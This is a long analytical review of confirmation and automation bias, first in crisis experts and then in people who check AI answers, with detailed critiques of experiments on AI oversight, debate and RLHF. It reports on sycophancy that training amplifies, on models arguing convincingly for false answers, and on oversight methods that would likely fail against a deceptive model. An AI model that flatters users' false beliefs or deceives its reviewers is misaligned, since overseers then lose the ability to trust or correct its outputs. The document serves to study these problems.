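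In the confirmation bias task, participants decided whether to help a company test a technology that used AI and satellites to assess crises. As in the simulation's survey, they then requested articles from a list of ten summaries, half in favour of such technology and half against.

| Result | Public | Government and non-profit workers | Crisis experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the certain outcome when told of lives saved / lives lost | 84% / 64% | 78% / 48% | 75% / 22% |
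| Average estimate after high / low figure, in $ million | 87.66 / 30.32 | 86.10 / 11.42 | 17.96 / 11.42 |
| Articles requested that supported / opposed their decision | 1.75 / 1.38 | 1.78 / 1.30 | 1.38 / 1.67 |

Framing and anchoring affected all three groups. The fourth task measured the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. Participants rated how strongly eight biases had influenced their own and others' decisions, and all three groups rated others as more biased than themselves.

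Paulus and colleagues conclude that the experts were the least biased group, but their results give this only limited support. In the framing task, the wording shifted the experts' choices by 53 percentage points, compared with 30 for the workers and 20 for the public. The researchers inferred a weaker effect in experts from a statistical model that predicted people's choices from the wording and their group. The model had no term for whether the wording affected some groups more than others, so it could show only that experts chose the certain outcome less often overall, which is evidence about their attitude to risk rather than their susceptibility to framing. With 21 experts, the larger shift could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that they were more susceptible.

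The researchers also found no reliable difference between the groups in the strength of the anchoring effect (p = .74), although the experts' two averages were closer together. The analysis included only 19 experts. The low-figure average is exactly the same for workers and experts, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The best support for the claim is that experts had a reliably smaller blind spot than the public, though not a reliably smaller one than the workers. But the experts answered about a recent humanitarian crisis, while the other groups answered about COVID-19. An expert who rates other people as more biased may also be right, and the task could not test this because it recorded only how people rated themselves and others.

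### Why the experts did not show confirmation bias

The public requested reliably more supporting than opposing articles. The gap was slightly larger among the workers, but the group was too small for the result to reach statistical significance (p = .089). The experts requested an average of 0.29 more opposing than supporting articles, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .602). The experts' result seems to conflict with the simulation, where the gap was 1.12 in favour of supporting datasets.

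A sample of 21 experts is too small to rule out a mild confirmation bias. If experts in general had the same leaning as the public, and their answers varied about as much, a study of this size would detect the leaning only about 15% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 180 experts. The researchers suggest that the experts deliberately looked for information that could prove them wrong, but their data do not establish this. They also found no significant difference between the three groups (p = .312).

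A leaning as strong as the simulation's is harder to reconcile with the survey. If the numbers of supporting and opposing articles each expert requested were unrelated, a rough 95% range for the average gap would run from 1.2 more opposing articles to 0.6 more supporting ones. The simulation's gap lies outside this range, although it is also uncertain.

Most people in the simulation were also experienced, so experience cannot explain the difference, but the tasks may. Participants in the simulation had worked on their decision for hours as a group, so they had more reason to protect it. The experts in the survey answered a yes-or-no question about a hypothetical company and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. The conflict between useful technology and privacy was also familiar in their field, and they may have wanted to read the objections whatever they had decided.

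The survey's design limits what it can establish about these causes. The researchers randomly assigned people to the wordings and anchors, so they can attribute the resulting differences to what people read. They could not randomly assign experience in crisis work. The experts also differed from the other groups in how they were recruited, whether they were paid and probably how much the subject interested them, and any of these could have affected how carefully they answered.

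The confirmation task also did not vary whether people had made a decision before choosing articles. Someone who likes new technology might agree to the test and also prefer to read about its benefits, even if the decision did not influence the reading. If some participants had chosen their articles before deciding, the researchers could have measured how much the decision itself affected the choice of articles.

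We can't yet conclude that professional analysts are immune to confirmation bias. Heerma van Voss and colleagues reported that training reduced it in national risk analysts; if so, those analysts had some bias before the training. Surveying a larger group of crisis experts about a decision they had worked on for hours would show whether commitment makes the bias appear.

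## How the same loop could arise when people review AI outputs

People who review AI outputs usually have not spent hours on a decision before they see an answer, so they have less to defend than the teams in the simulation. A similar loop could still form, because reviewers start with the model's conclusion and pass it on when they approve it. Whether confirmation bias contributes depends on how they treat evidence that the conclusion is wrong.

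### From biased data to a flawed output

Suppose a health ministry uses a model to read reports from 40 clinics and fill in a table of infections by district. The model skips two clinics, so one district's total is far too low. This table corresponds to the biased infection data in the simulation. A reviewer compares ten entries with the reports, finds no mistakes and approves the table. The approval corresponds to the analysts' maps, since an official who has not read the reports relies on it as a sign that the figures are fit to use. The official sends few supplies to the district. When a nurse there phones to say the wards are full, the official may dismiss the call as an exception because the approved table shows few cases.

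Sometimes the approval goes to a training process instead of an official, and later outputs may then repeat the fault. The simulation did not include this kind of feedback, but it occurred in Yemen, where funding decisions influenced which data organisations collected next.

The two settings also differ in ways that could make the bias weaker or stronger. Analysts reach a first conclusion themselves, while a reviewer gets one from the AI. A reviewer who has no opinion yet has no belief to protect, and may start defending the AI's answer only after approving it. Clinicians and other experts who form their own view before seeing the AI's answer are more like the analysts.

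An approval also carries less information than a map. In the simulation, an analyst could warn a decision-maker that the data might be incomplete, but a reviewer who clicks "approve" leaves the same record whether they are 55% or 99% sure.

Unlike a spreadsheet, a model can also produce arguments for its answer. If the reviewer asks whether the table includes every clinic, the model may give a confident explanation of why it does. That explanation is good evidence only if the model would be unlikely to produce an equally convincing one for an incomplete table. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and others in which a model argued for a single answer, right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, and their accuracy fell.

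Finally, a chat model's output can depend on what the user already believes, whereas the infection tables in the simulation were the same whatever the analysts believed. *Beyond Isolation* (von Felten, 2025), a position paper on how human and AI biases interact, describes asking ChatGPT whether the political right was destroying democracy, and then asking the same about the left. ChatGPT listed actions by the right that critics consider a threat, but for the left it mostly asked what the user was worried about. One exchange on each side is not enough to measure political bias, but it shows how a leading question can bring back material that supports the belief behind it.

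### When trusting the model is reasonable

A reviewer who sticks with an AI answer despite contrary evidence is not necessarily biased. *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, recommends treating confirmation bias as a normal form of reasoning and asking under what conditions it fails. If a model is usually right, a reviewer should need fairly strong evidence to reject its answer, and can use probability theory to work out how strong.

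The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A model that is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule requires the reviewer to multiply these prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, in which each piece of evidence can have a weight, w:

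log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + w₁ × log(LR₁) + w₂ × log(LR₂) + …

Here each likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the AI's answer is right, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. Contrary evidence has a ratio below 1, so its logarithm is negative and lowers the total. A sound reviewer gives every piece of evidence a weight of 1. A reviewer with a confirmation bias towards the answer gives contrary evidence a weight below 1 while counting supporting evidence in full. The sum is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so two websites that copied the same article should count as one piece.

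In a hypothetical example, a model gives 200 answers, of which 150 (75%) are right and 50 are wrong. The reviewer searches a reference work for passages that contradict each answer. The search finds one for 30 of the 50 wrong answers (60%) and, because the reference work has its own mistakes, for 15 of the 150 right answers (10%). A contradiction is therefore six times as likely when the answer is wrong. Of the 45 contradicted answers, 15 (33%) are right, so a sound reviewer rejects them. The rule gives the same result, since dividing the starting odds of 3 to 1 that an answer is right by 6 gives odds of 1 to 2.

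A reviewer who gives the contradiction half weight divides the odds by the square root of 6, about 2.45. The odds are then 1.22 to 1, a probability of 55%, and the reviewer accepts the answer.

Of the 200 answers, the sound reviewer judges 165 correctly (82.5%). The biased reviewer accepts every answer and is right about 150 (75%), the same accuracy the ministry or developer would have had without a reviewer. This is why Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any method of overseeing AI with simply accepting all of the model's answers.

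The same half weight does no harm in other cases. If the model is right 95% of the time, its odds are 19 to 1, and a contradiction lowers them to about 3 to 1, or 76%. Even a sound reviewer should then accept the answer, provided that wrongly accepting an answer is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. With evidence of this strength, halving its weight changes the decision only for models that are right between about 71% and 86% of the time. Both reviewers reject the answer if the model is less accurate than that and accept it if the model is more accurate.

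That range moves up when approving a wrong answer is especially harmful. If approving a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the reviewer should approve only when at least 90% sure. The half weight then matters for models that are right between about 96% and 98% of the time, so the bias can still cause harm in high-stakes work even when the model is more accurate.

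The three forms of confirmation bias also affect different parts of the rule. A biased search leaves contrary evidence out of the sum, biased interpretation distorts the likelihood ratio assigned to it, and biased weighing lowers w. More evidence can make up for biased weighing. In the example, a second independent contradiction would bring the half-weight reviewer down to 33% as well. But a reviewer who stops looking after the first contradiction, or never looks, will not find the second.

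Real people do not apply a constant weight. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 US residents to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants stated a probability (the prior), saw an AI recommendation (the evidence) that was right 76% of the time, and could then revise their judgment. When the rule also allows a weight on the prior, the weights that best fit 60,252 pairs of judgments were 0.51 for the recommendation and 0.78 for the prior.

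These averages hide a pattern that the rule does not predict. Participants who were almost certain that someone was under 21 gave an average probability of 2.5% that the person was over 21. When the AI disagreed, they raised it to 31.8%, although giving the recommendation full weight would have raised it only to about 7%. Participants who were unsure changed their estimates by about 8 percentage points when the AI contradicted their leaning, although full weight would have changed them by more than 20. The most certain participants therefore moved furthest, whereas confirmation bias would predict that they resist contrary evidence most. They may have had good reason to move, since participants' first judgments were right only 62% of the time. However, the AI's recommendation was not fully independent evidence, because it had judged the same photographs. The rule is therefore more useful as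 a standard for what reviewers should conclude than as a description of how they think.

### Telling the biases apart

The reviewer who ended at 55% in the example could have got there without confirmation bias. Someone who initially believed that the model was right 88% of the time, instead of 75%, would reach 55% after giving the contradiction full weight. Someone else might start at 75% and give half weight to all evidence. Experimenters can detect an inflated prior by asking for a probability before they show any evidence. They can detect general underreaction by giving some reviewers supporting evidence of the same strength, which should raise 75% to 95%. Only a reviewer who gives full weight to supporting evidence and less to contrary evidence shows confirmation bias.

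Experimenters also need to record the reviewer's own answer before revealing the model's, so they can tell which of the two the reviewer is protecting. The following comparisons would then help separate the explanations.

| Explanation | What the experimenter varies | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Whether equally strong evidence supports or opposes the reviewer's own first answer | Opposing evidence counts for less, even when the AI also opposes that answer |
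| Automation bias | Whether a wrong answer carries the label of an AI or of a person with the same record of accuracy | Reviewers give up correct answers more often for the AI |
| Anchoring | A starting figure that reviewers know is random | Final estimates stay too close to the figure |
| Warranted trust | The model's known accuracy and the strength of the evidence | Acceptance rises and falls roughly as the updating rule requires |

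Existing studies use simpler measures. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI predictions. They counted a case as automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold and the second, like the AI's prediction, was on the wrong side. This happened in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because an expert can give a different estimate of the same image two weeks later. A group that repeated the task without AI would show how often estimates move to the wrong side of the threshold anyway.

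Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by how far experts moved towards the AI's prediction. A common measure, the weight of advice, is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. But as Rosbach and colleagues point out, moving halfway towards a good, independent adviser is generally sensible, so the measure cannot distinguish anchoring from warranted trust. Researchers can separate the two by showing people a random figure, which deserves no weight.

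Another test changes the order of the evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that order is irrelevant under Bayes' rule, because multiplying the same odds and ratios in any order gives the same result. If reviewers who see a contradiction first end up less confident than those who see it last, they are not following the rule. This result would not show whether the early evidence served as an anchor or created a belief that reviewers then protected.

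A test of warranted trust must include correct AI outputs as well as incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses a definition based on telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends measuring error detection together with whether reviewers leave correct output alone.

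*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. It coded following incorrect advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion, and found algorithm aversion more common in both groups. But a sound reviewer, who weighs all the available evidence correctly, can still make both mistakes. In the example with 200 answers, the sound reviewer accepts 20 wrong answers for which the search found no contradiction and rejects 15 right ones for which it found one. The study's coding would count the 20 acceptances as automation bias and the 15 rejections as algorithm aversion.

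Reviewers who avoid the effort of correcting an error can also look biased. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they had more favourable attitudes to AI. The link with attitudes fits automation bias. The effect of effort could come from people who doubted a suggestion but did not think it worth fixing, much as the analysts in the simulation left a known fault in their data. Asking reviewers both whether they accept an answer and how likely they think it is to be right would help distinguish mistaken belief from unwillingness to do the work.

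### How approvals become a training signal

Developers often train models on raters' choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first use the choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much raters would probably like them. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

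The scores are often calculated with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. Suppose 60% of raters share a misconception and prefer an answer that agrees with it, while the other 40% prefer an answer that corrects it. The answer that agrees with the misconception then scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

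Hiring more raters would not remove this gap. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that random mistakes tend to cancel out over many judgments, but a shared leaning does not. With 100,000 raters, the preference would still be 60%, only measured more precisely. Checking whether raters agree may not reveal the problem either, because they agree on the wrong answer. The paper is about raters whose judgment shifts under stressful working conditions, which it presents as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Its point about averaging applies equally to a shared confirmation bias.

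Training can make the leaning stronger. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's belief even when the belief is false. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(β × score difference), where β measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to agree with the misconception or correct it. With β = 1, the odds of agreeing become 1.5 to 1, so the model agrees 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 5, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and it agrees 88% of the time.

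Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and had the reward models score them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. Feedback from raters can therefore also teach a model to correct mistakes, and on most of these questions the reward models favoured correction.

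These results do not show how much of the problem comes from confirmation bias. Raters may prefer an agreeable answer because it seems kinder or more supportive, even if they know that the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues distinguish this from self-agreement, in which raters favour an answer because it matches their own beliefs. Only self-agreement is a form of confirmation bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that models will become more sycophantic when the person who writes a question also rates the answers, since that person is more likely to share the belief expressed in it. An experiment could test this by recording raters' beliefs beforehand and comparing people who rate answers to their own questions with people who rate answers to someone else's.

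If self-agreement matters, training could complete the loop. Reviewers would approve answers that fit their beliefs, and the next model would give them more such answers. They might then mistake the model's agreement for independent support, when it partly reflects their own earlier approvals. If the model would be about as likely to agree with them even if they were wrong, its agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and, under the updating rule, should hardly change their beliefs.

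Some evidence suggests that AI outputs can influence people's beliefs in this way. Von Felten describes an experiment by Glickman and Sharot in which people made more biased judgments after seeing images from an AI generator that over-represented white men as financial managers. This evidence covers the model's effect on people, but not whether their judgments then affect the model through training. The same research suggests that accurate AI advice can improve people's judgment, so a loop that starts with sound approvals might reduce errors instead of repeating them.

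## Experiments in which people check AI answers

The feedback loop through training would take months to observe, but a single step of it is easy to study. An experimenter gives people an AI answer, lets them check it, and records whether they accept it. The experiments so far leave little doubt that people defer to AI answers, including wrong ones. Confirmation bias is harder to establish, because few researchers examined how people treated evidence for and against their existing beliefs.

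### Questioning a model about hard problems

Recchia and colleagues ran two such experiments. For Study 1, they recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered subjects most participants would know little about: contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then chatted with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an OpenAI model from March 2023, and gave their estimates again. Participants were not allowed to use outside sources, and they spent about seven minutes on a typical question.

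The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand. Each participant received three questions the model had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly, but knew only that the assistant was right most of the time. A tutorial suggested ways to expose mistakes, such as resetting the chat and asking again to see whether the model contradicted itself.

Before the chat, participants were right 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time. They would have done better by accepting all the model's original answers, which were right 75% of the time, and the difference was statistically significant (p = .007).

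The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of these (38%), while coin flips would have given about half. The overall score implies that they also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 correct answers.

In 40 of the 72 successes, participants checked the model skilfully, by catching it contradicting itself, piecing the answer together from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the chat despite having given the wrong one earlier. In the remaining 12, participants had entered the opposite of what they meant, used an outside source, already known the answer, or learned nothing useful and picked the right answer anyway.

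The 100 or so losses could reflect confirmation bias, if people were protecting their first answers. Even when participants said they were doing more than guessing, they were right only 60% of the time, so someone who disagreed with the model and had learned nothing else should usually have accepted the model's answer. But a confusing chat could also have led people to abandon an initial answer that was right. The overall figures cannot separate these explanations, but counting how many of the losses matched the participant's first answer would help.

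### Arguments for both answers

Before the chat, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Recchia and colleagues hoped this would reduce confirmation bias, as the technique of "considering the opposite" had done in other settings.

| Result in Study 1 | Without arguments | With arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (model alone: 75%) | 69% | 73% |
| Average movement towards the model's answer, in log-odds | 1.60 | 1.07 |
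| Where that movement would take a belief of 50% | 83% | 74% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The arguments made people more cautious about the model. Under the updating rule, an answer from a source that is right 75% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 3, which should move a person by log 3, or 1.10. People who had read both arguments moved by almost exactly this amount on average, while the others moved considerably more. This standard is rough because participants did not know the 75% figure and the chat gave them evidence besides the model's answer.

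Across both groups, participants moved by 1.51 towards the model's original answer when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The arguments did not significantly widen this gap (p = .48). They did improve accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong (p < .001), with no matching loss on the others. However, the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

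The group that read the arguments also had a worse Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth. The score penalises both confident errors and hesitant correct answers, and Recchia and colleagues attribute the difference to the hesitation. The group without arguments usually deferred confidently to the model, which was usually right. With a less accurate model, the cautious group might have scored better.

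The drop from 1.60 to 1.07 doesn't show that the arguments reduced confirmation bias. People may have become fairer towards contrary evidence, or they may simply have learned to trust the model less. Someone who reads a fluent case for both answers, one of which must be wrong, learns that the model can argue well for a false claim and can reasonably give its arguments less weight afterwards. The reason for the drop may not matter much to a developer who wants fewer wrong approvals, but it affects whether training in fair-mindedness would have the same effect.

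Half of the participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus if a model became at least 10 percentage points more accurate by imitating their way of questioning. They did not do detectably better than the others, and nobody earned the bonus. The best participant's chats raised the imitating model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, probably because the chats were long and gave the model more room to reason, not because the questions were unusually clever.

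### An earlier and more hopeful result

Study 1 partly follows an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who chatted with a model did better than both the model alone and people without help. This suggested ordinary conversation might be enough for people to oversee a model that knew more than they did. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the result.

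On MMLU, a set of factual exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8, which also suggests that long questioning was not the key to success. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. A person and a model can do better together this way than either does alone, even if no one finds a flaw in an argument, because each knows things the other doesn't. As models learn more, there will be fewer questions that people can answer and models can't.

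The message counts alone are weak evidence for this. Hard questions lead to both long chats and wrong answers, so the pattern would appear even if questioning helped. The reanalysis also found no such pattern on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages, where right and wrong answers both followed about 4.5 messages. Study 1 gives stronger support, since few participants knew the subjects and the advantage over the model disappeared. But the two experiments used different models and questions, so missing knowledge may not be the only reason it disappeared.

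### Twenty minutes of research

Seven minutes with a chatbot and no internet access gives people little chance to check its answers, so for Study 2 Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK who had already completed a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave their own probabilities, read an answer and explanation by gpt-4-0613, a model from June 2023, and gave new probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI tools and gave their final probabilities. The model's answers were again right 75% of the time.

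Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that the same model had written to help people check its answer. For example, one task was to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations differed in one word, and the list included a suggestion to look up the exact meaning of each version.

The lists of suggested questions did not help. Freelancers who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw only the model's answer. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. The quality of the questions may have been the reason, since experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

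The result also varied between two rounds of recruitment. Among the first 67 people, those with lists did reliably worse than those without (72% against 74%). Among the remaining 39, they did about as well as the others (75% against 74%). Between the rounds, the researchers had added a bonus of $15 for each correct answer and changed the instructions. The second round was too small to show whether these changes caused the difference.

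A further ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and scored 73% on average. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers who had seen the AI answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The difference in spread is consistent with deference, since people who rely on the same answers end up with similar scores. But the ten people were not randomly assigned, and in such a small group a few unusual individuals could have produced the same spread.

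### Why confidence in wrong answers rose

Participants became more confident in the model's answer after reading it, and more confident still after about 20 minutes of searching, even when the answer was wrong. This second increase is the best evidence for confirmation bias in these experiments. It occurred in both rounds, including the one with a bonus for each correct answer.

If reviewers judge correctly how strong each piece of evidence is, research should on average lower their confidence in wrong answers, because evidence for an answer is less common when the answer is wrong. Some reviewers will find misleading sources and become more confident in a wrong answer, but a rise in average confidence is a sign that something went wrong.

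Recchia and colleagues think that participants expected the model to be right and grew more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims. But wrong answers often contain many true statements. Suppose that 95% of the checkable claims in right answers are true, and 80% of those in wrong answers. A claim is then only about 1.19 times as likely to be confirmed if the answer is right (a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80). A reviewer who is initially 75% confident in the answer and independently confirms three claims should end up about 83% confident. A reviewer who assumes each confirmation is twice as likely if the answer is right would end up 96% confident.

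The first round's instructions may have encouraged this mistake. Participants who finished early had to spend the remaining minutes verifying specific claims in the AI's answer, which resembles testing only the number sequences that fit one's guess. The researchers dropped this requirement in the second round, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

Two other explanations do not involve any preference for the model's answer. People who search the web may make the same mistakes as a model, because models learn largely from the same kind of material. For example, a non-expert who reads a popular but mistaken account of a legal rule could become more confident in the wrong answer. Alternatively, people may become surer of almost any conclusion after working on it for 20 minutes.

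The ten people who saw no AI answers could help to separate these possibilities. If they also moved towards the model's wrong answers during their research, the sources were probably the cause. If they didn't, the main groups probably moved towards those answers because they saw the model's answer first. The ten people's overall score can't show which explanation is right, because seeing the AI answers might have helped the freelancers on some questions and hurt them on others.

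The freelancers recorded their own probabilities before seeing the model's answer, so researchers could also look at those who initially favored a different answer. If these people still became more confident in the model's wrong answers during their research, they were not protecting their original view. They might instead have deferred to the model and then protected the view they had adopted from it a few minutes earlier, which would still be confirmation bias. This explanation best fits Recchia and colleagues' account, but their experiment does not establish it.

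### What the older models limit

Both models date from 2023 and are much weaker than those available at the end of 2026, and some of the findings depend on that weakness. The 40 successful checks in Study 1 relied heavily on contradictions, and there would be fewer of these if a model gave a consistent but wrong account. Recchia and colleagues also warn that the method would probably fail against a model that is good at deceiving people. Today's reviewers may therefore catch even fewer wrong answers by questioning a model than these participants did.

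The failure of the research lists may not last as long, because a better model could write more useful questions. The comparison with accepting every answer depends less on the age of the models. The researchers chose questions that kept accuracy at 75%, and others could do the same for a current model by choosing harder ones. People would then see a similar mix of right and wrong answers, although the mistakes would probably be harder to spot.

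### Checking figures from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check AI answers when they can see the source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this experiment, which had 2,784 participants. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement they had to mark as correct or incorrect, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, for example from business travel.

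No AI was involved. The researchers wrote the values themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same material. This let them control where the errors appeared. They varied three conditions at random:

- whether people who marked a value as incorrect also had to enter the right one
- whether the values for the first three tables were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75

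They then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong values.

Having to supply the right value made people miss more errors but raise fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% without the requirement, and there was no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for other factors. The requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making their judgments worse overall. It may even have helped some of them, because a person who looks for the right figure and arrives at the AI's figure will realise there was no error.

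The accuracy of the first three values had no measurable effect on what people did later. If participants had formed an early belief about the AI and then protected it, those who had seen three correct values should have missed more of the later errors. The result counts against this kind of confirmation bias, but not decisively, because participants who overlooked the early errors had no reason to trust the AI less. The bonus also made no meaningful difference.

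### Attitudes to AI and the errors people missed

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Sceptics caught more errors than people with favourable attitudes. They also raised more false alarms, but were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

The sceptics' advantage in accuracy depends partly on how often the AI was wrong. Four of the seven values were errors, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything only 43%. Most useful AI tools make far fewer mistakes. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct values, while an enthusiast catches 65% and wrongly rejects 20%. In this experiment, the sceptic would have scored about 73% and the enthusiast 71%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the sceptic would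 score about 71% and the enthusiast 79%. The result therefore doesn't show that sceptics make better reviewers in general, although they may be the better choice where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct value.

Nobody assigned attitudes at random, so something else may explain the link. People who understand the tables better might also be more critical of AI. Even if the attitudes are the cause, the result fits automation bias better than confirmation bias, because participants had no opinion about a company's emissions before they saw the AI's value.

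Participants missed many of the errors simply because they didn't know the relevant rules. They caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand what counts as a company's emissions. In one table, the AI's value was correct but seemed wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Neither deference nor confirmation bias explains this result, because people rejected a correct AI value. Reviewers who don't know the rule will struggle with such cases even if they are open-minded.

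Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI values, so their experiment cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused. A hiring experiment did include this comparison. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants who chose between job candidates showed little bias when they worked alone. When they received biased recommendations from a simulated AI, their choices followed the same bias, and with severely biased recommendations they agreed with the AI about 90% of the time. This is strong evidence of deference, because if their own prejudices had led them to accept the recommendations, those prejudices would probably have shown in the choices they made alone.

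### Two suggestions from a newer model

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people and GPT-5-mini, a more recent OpenAI model, on difficult questions about science, facts, long texts and whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. For the questions on which the model was least confident, they showed some participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Like the two arguments in Study 1, the two answers give people an alternative to consider.

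On these questions, people without help were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%. People who saw the two suggestions were right 38.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as people relying too much on the model. But the suggestions did not make people less accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Because there were more of those questions, the gain on them accounts for about a third of the total improvement.

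Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. The researchers call this anchoring, though it could also be deference to the model's ranking. Either way, a second answer is less useful for correcting errors when people can guess which answer the model ranked higher.

The experiment also gives a rough limit on what better reviewing could add. The model answered 68.9% of the whole test set correctly, and on only 8.9% of the questions was the model wrong and the majority of participants right. Even a perfect method for deciding when to overrule the model could therefore have added only about 9 percentage points, unless it also helped people find answers they would otherwise have missed. The best method the researchers tried, which chose between the person's answer and the model's based on the confidence of each, added 0.4 points.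 The participants were not experts, and specialists might have corrected more of the model's errors.

### Debates that hide the model's preference

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing confirmation bias because it measured what people believed beforehand. In its experiments with 507 people, about half started with a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then judged two competing, more specific claims, one of which was easier to accept for someone who held that belief. In this example, that claim was that the United States had only funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, and the other was that it had banned such flights and so restricted an existing market.

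In one condition, two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028). In another condition, a single copy argued for one claim, right or wrong, while the participant asked questions. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The contrast is less certain than it looks from these figures. The people who read debates started about ten points lower and had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so the difference between their final scores could also be due to chance (p is roughly .25). Three other groups also read debates, and their accuracy rose by between 4 and 11 points. None of these gains was statistically significant on its own, but gains in all three groups make it more likely that debate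 helped.

When the same model argues for both sides in a debate, a participant who believes that the model is usually right still doesn't know which claim to accept. The improvement suggests that people can use contrary evidence to correct a mistaken belief when they have no AI verdict to follow. The beliefs in this experiment were probably weak, though, because the researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar subjects. People who were less confident beforehand improved by about 4 points more than the others, as confirmation bias would predict, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

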